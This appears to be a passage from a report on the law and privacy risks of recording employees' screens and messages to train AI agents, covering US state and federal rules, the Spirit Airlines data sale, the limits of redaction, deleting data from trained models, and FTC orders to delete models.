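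One person's consent is enough under the act, and an employer can usually obtain it by having staff accept a computer monitoring policy. Another exception covers some monitoring in the ordinary course of business, and a company may generally read messages stored on its own systems. Some courts have also held that software that logs keystrokes inside the computer doesn't intercept anything, because no message is being sent yet. But if the recorder captured the password to an employee's private email account and a manager used it to log in, the company would probably violate the act.

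Employees can also sue for invasion of privacy, but they have to show that they could reasonably expect privacy, which is hard on a company laptop with a notice about recording. Telling employees about the recorder therefore removes most of the legal risk in much of the United States, while a company in Munich has further duties.

New York has required such notice since May 2022. An employer that monitors email, phone or internet use must inform new employees in writing, get them to acknowledge it and post the notice where staff can see it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. None of the three laws gives employees a right to refuse or restricts what the employer does with the recordings.

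California goes further. Since January 2023, employees of larger companies there have had the same rights under the state's privacy law as customers. The company must tell the people in its San Francisco office what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. They can ask for a copy, ask for corrections or deletion, and forbid the company to sell the data. Its use of the data must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, a requirement similar to the European rules. The right to deletion has several exceptions, including one for internal uses that people would reasonably expect.

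California's rules on risk assessments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a company to do an assessment before it starts using sensitive personal information. This includes passwords for accounts and the contents of messages not meant for the company. The rules exempt some routine uses of employees' data, such as payroll, but not training an agent. A company that records everything on the screen will therefore almost certainly need to do an assessment. The rules separately require one for using personal data to train systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, or that recognise faces or emotions, but this requirement wouldn't cover an agent that books meeting rooms.

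The company carries out the assessment itself, and there is no works council to object to the result. For recordings that began before 2026, the company has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

Federal labour law provides a different kind of protection. Under the National Labor Relations Act, employees may act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union, and an employer may not spy on them while they do so. At Meta, employees petitioned against a recorder that covered the company's internal chat. Such a recorder doesn't break the law merely because it happens to capture a petition, if the employer installed it for ordinary business reasons. Searching the recordings for the organisers would be illegal, and so would installing the recorder because people had begun to organise. (Managers and supervisors don't have this protection.)

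In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, proposed treating very intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. If employees have a union, their employer usually has to bargain with it before introducing a new kind of monitoring.

### Bills on training with workers' data

Washington state's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would stop employers from reusing emails and chat messages to train AI, whether their own or another company's (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). It would also ban the sale of workplace records, even with identifying details removed. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that employers can currently treat staff messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". In early December 2026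 the bill was still a proposal, and the legislature was not due to meet again until January 2027.

California's governor signed a group of laws on AI at work at the end of September, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes several of them. One bans managers from using AI to fire or discipline people without human oversight, and others ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to monitor workers' emotions. An employer could comply with all of these laws and still train an agent on its employees' keystrokes.

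The argument for a law like Washington's is that rules about individual sales come too late. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told a court that if employers can sell workers' data, they "will be encouraged to collect as much data as possible" (EPIC, *Companies are selling worker data to train AI*). The argument against it is that a complete ban would also stop uses that many workers might welcome, such as the customer-support tool that helped new employees learn faster.

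### Correspondents, customers and former employers

Even if all 500 employees agreed to the recording, their consent would not cover the people who write to them, who have their own rights in the EU. The company must normally inform these people within a month that it has their data. It can skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect people in another way, such as by publishing a general notice. Customers who learn that their messages are being used can object.

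Recording only American laptops doesn't necessarily avoid the GDPR. If an employee in Munich writes to a colleague in New York, her message appears on a recorded screen. The law can apply to companies outside the EU, and a company with an office in Munich would have trouble arguing that the message was unrelated to that office.

American law protects correspondents less, since the federal rule requires only the recipient's consent. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, which matters if the recorder also captures audio from video calls.

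Former employers can have an interest in the data too. WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI, working with the training-data supplier Handshake AI, was asking contractors to upload work from past jobs. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for doing so. An intellectual-property lawyer told the magazine that the approach was risky for an AI lab because it relied on each contractor to recognise what was confidential.

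A contractor who gives an AI company files from a past job may have no right to share them, because employment contracts often say that such files belong to the employer. Removing a client's name from a financial model doesn't protect the employer's trade secrets if the formulas are the secret. The former employer could sue the contractor for breach of contract. It could also sue the AI company for taking trade secrets if it could show that the company had reason to know the contractor had no right to share them.

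### The sale of Spirit Airlines' messages

Companies that close down can sell their records. The largest known sale is by Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Google outbid Mercor in August and agreed to pay $10 million for the airline's data, which included 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 176,000 employee records. At those numbers, the price is less than two cents per email or Teams message. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a later court filing with much higher numbers, including about 1.9 billion emails.

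US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information that customers gave a company if the company promised in its privacy policy not to pass it on. It has no equivalent rule for what employees wrote at work, so the flight attendants' union had to object on the employees' behalf, and 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that the union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google made concessions. Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records and identity documents. Spirit's remaining data would go through a process to remove identifying details, and an independent assessor chosen with the union would check the result. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone. The judge approved the sale on 17 November.

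These terms are much better than most employees could get, and they came about because a union had the money and expertise to go to court. They don't give any employee the right to keep their own messages out of the sale. It is also not entirely clear what the sale covers, because *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) lists customers' booking and frequent-flyer information, whereas Smalley mentions only employees' data.

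Smaller sales attract far less scrutiny. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, had handled more than 150 sales of code or workplace data by October, and nearly half of its clients' closures now include such a sale. A founder who closed a cryptocurrency startup received about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its documents and messages. Companies still in business are also getting offers. In pitches WIRED reviewed, brokers mentioned fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for a company's internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

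A European company would find it much harder to sell such records. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, argues that a company can't sell rights it never had. Purpose limitation still applies after a company fails, and customers gave the startup their details to receive a service, not to train SpaceX's chatbot.

### How well the safeguards work

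Redaction, or removing sensitive details, is the safeguard that companies mention most, but even a low error rate leaves many private emails exposed in a large collection. If 1% of Spirit's 100 million emails contained something private and the software found 99% of these, it would still miss 10,000 emails. Removing names also doesn't always hide who a person is. Coworkers could recognize the only pilot who landed in Cleveland with a broken window, even if the email left out the pilot's name.

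More thorough redaction makes the data less useful. If the software replaces every name with the same blank, an agent can't learn who approves expenses and who only receives a copy. Consistent false names would solve that problem, but a single email revealing who "Person 17" is would identify that person throughout the archive.

Access limits are essential but easy to get wrong, as Meta discovered when its recordings turned out to be open to the whole company. A limit on how long an employer keeps recordings is more dependable because it still helps when other safeguards fail. A breach exposes about 22 working days per employee if the employer deletes recordings after 30 days, and more than 400 if it keeps them for two years. Developers dislike such limits because they want to train the next model on the same data, and employers have another reason to keep the data because they can sell archives.

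Voluntary participation best protects the employee's own privacy, as long as nobody punishes those who decline. I think a sensible programme would also record only selected applications, filter the data on the laptop, and let employees review each recording before the company sees it, as OpenCUA's annotators could. It would collect far less data than Meta did, but most of the data it left out would have little training value.

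### Deleting the log and deleting the model

Suppose an employee asks the company to delete her recordings after it has trained the agent. The company can erase the files, but this doesn't change the agent. At each step, training adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ by a small amount to make the recorded actions more likely:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_{(o,\,a)\in B} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

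Here $B$ is a small batch of recorded situations and actions, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Once the company has made the adjustment, it no longer needs the batch. If 70 of 100 people dismissed a security update and the agent learned to dismiss it 70% of the time, the agent will keep doing so after the company deletes all 100 recordings.

The company can't subtract her contribution either, because every later adjustment started from weights that her data had already changed. The reliable method is to retrain without her data, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before it learned from her. If she was one of the 70, the retrained agent would dismiss the update 69/99 of the time, or about 69.7%. Retraining a large model for such a small difference is hard to justify. But the model may also have memorised something that only she typed, such as a phone number, and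 removing that would matter a lot to her.

A developer who expects such requests could divide the employees into 20 groups, train a separate model on each group's data and combine the models' predictions. It would then have to retrain only one model when an employee asked for deletion. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, which will usually make the agent worse. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the right to object is largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. An employee who wants to object should therefore do so before training starts, which is why the EDPB's suggested delay is useful.

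A company's obligations for a trained model under European law depend on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB calls a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The law firm A&O Shearman describes this as a high bar, and the company would have to produce evidence that its model met it. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data and, in serious cases, the model. But the EDPB says the GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful, so a company fined for the recording could still keep the agent.

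In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to delete models or algorithms along with the data used to build them. In 2019 it issued such an order to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data under false pretences. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the models it had trained on users' photos. Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 the FTC ordered the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to delete algorithms based on data collected from children without their parents' permission.

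The case most like workplace recording involves Ring, which makes home security cameras. According to the FTC, Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on videos without consent. A 2023 settlement required Ring to delete the videos it had reviewed unlawfully and the models derived from them.

The people in these cases were customers, app users and social media users, and it is unclear whether the FTC would take the same action on behalf of employees. The FTC's case would be strongest against an employer that had broken a specific promise, for example by training on messages it had said it would filter out. An employer that accurately told its American staff what it would record and why could probably keep both the recordings and the agent trained on them.
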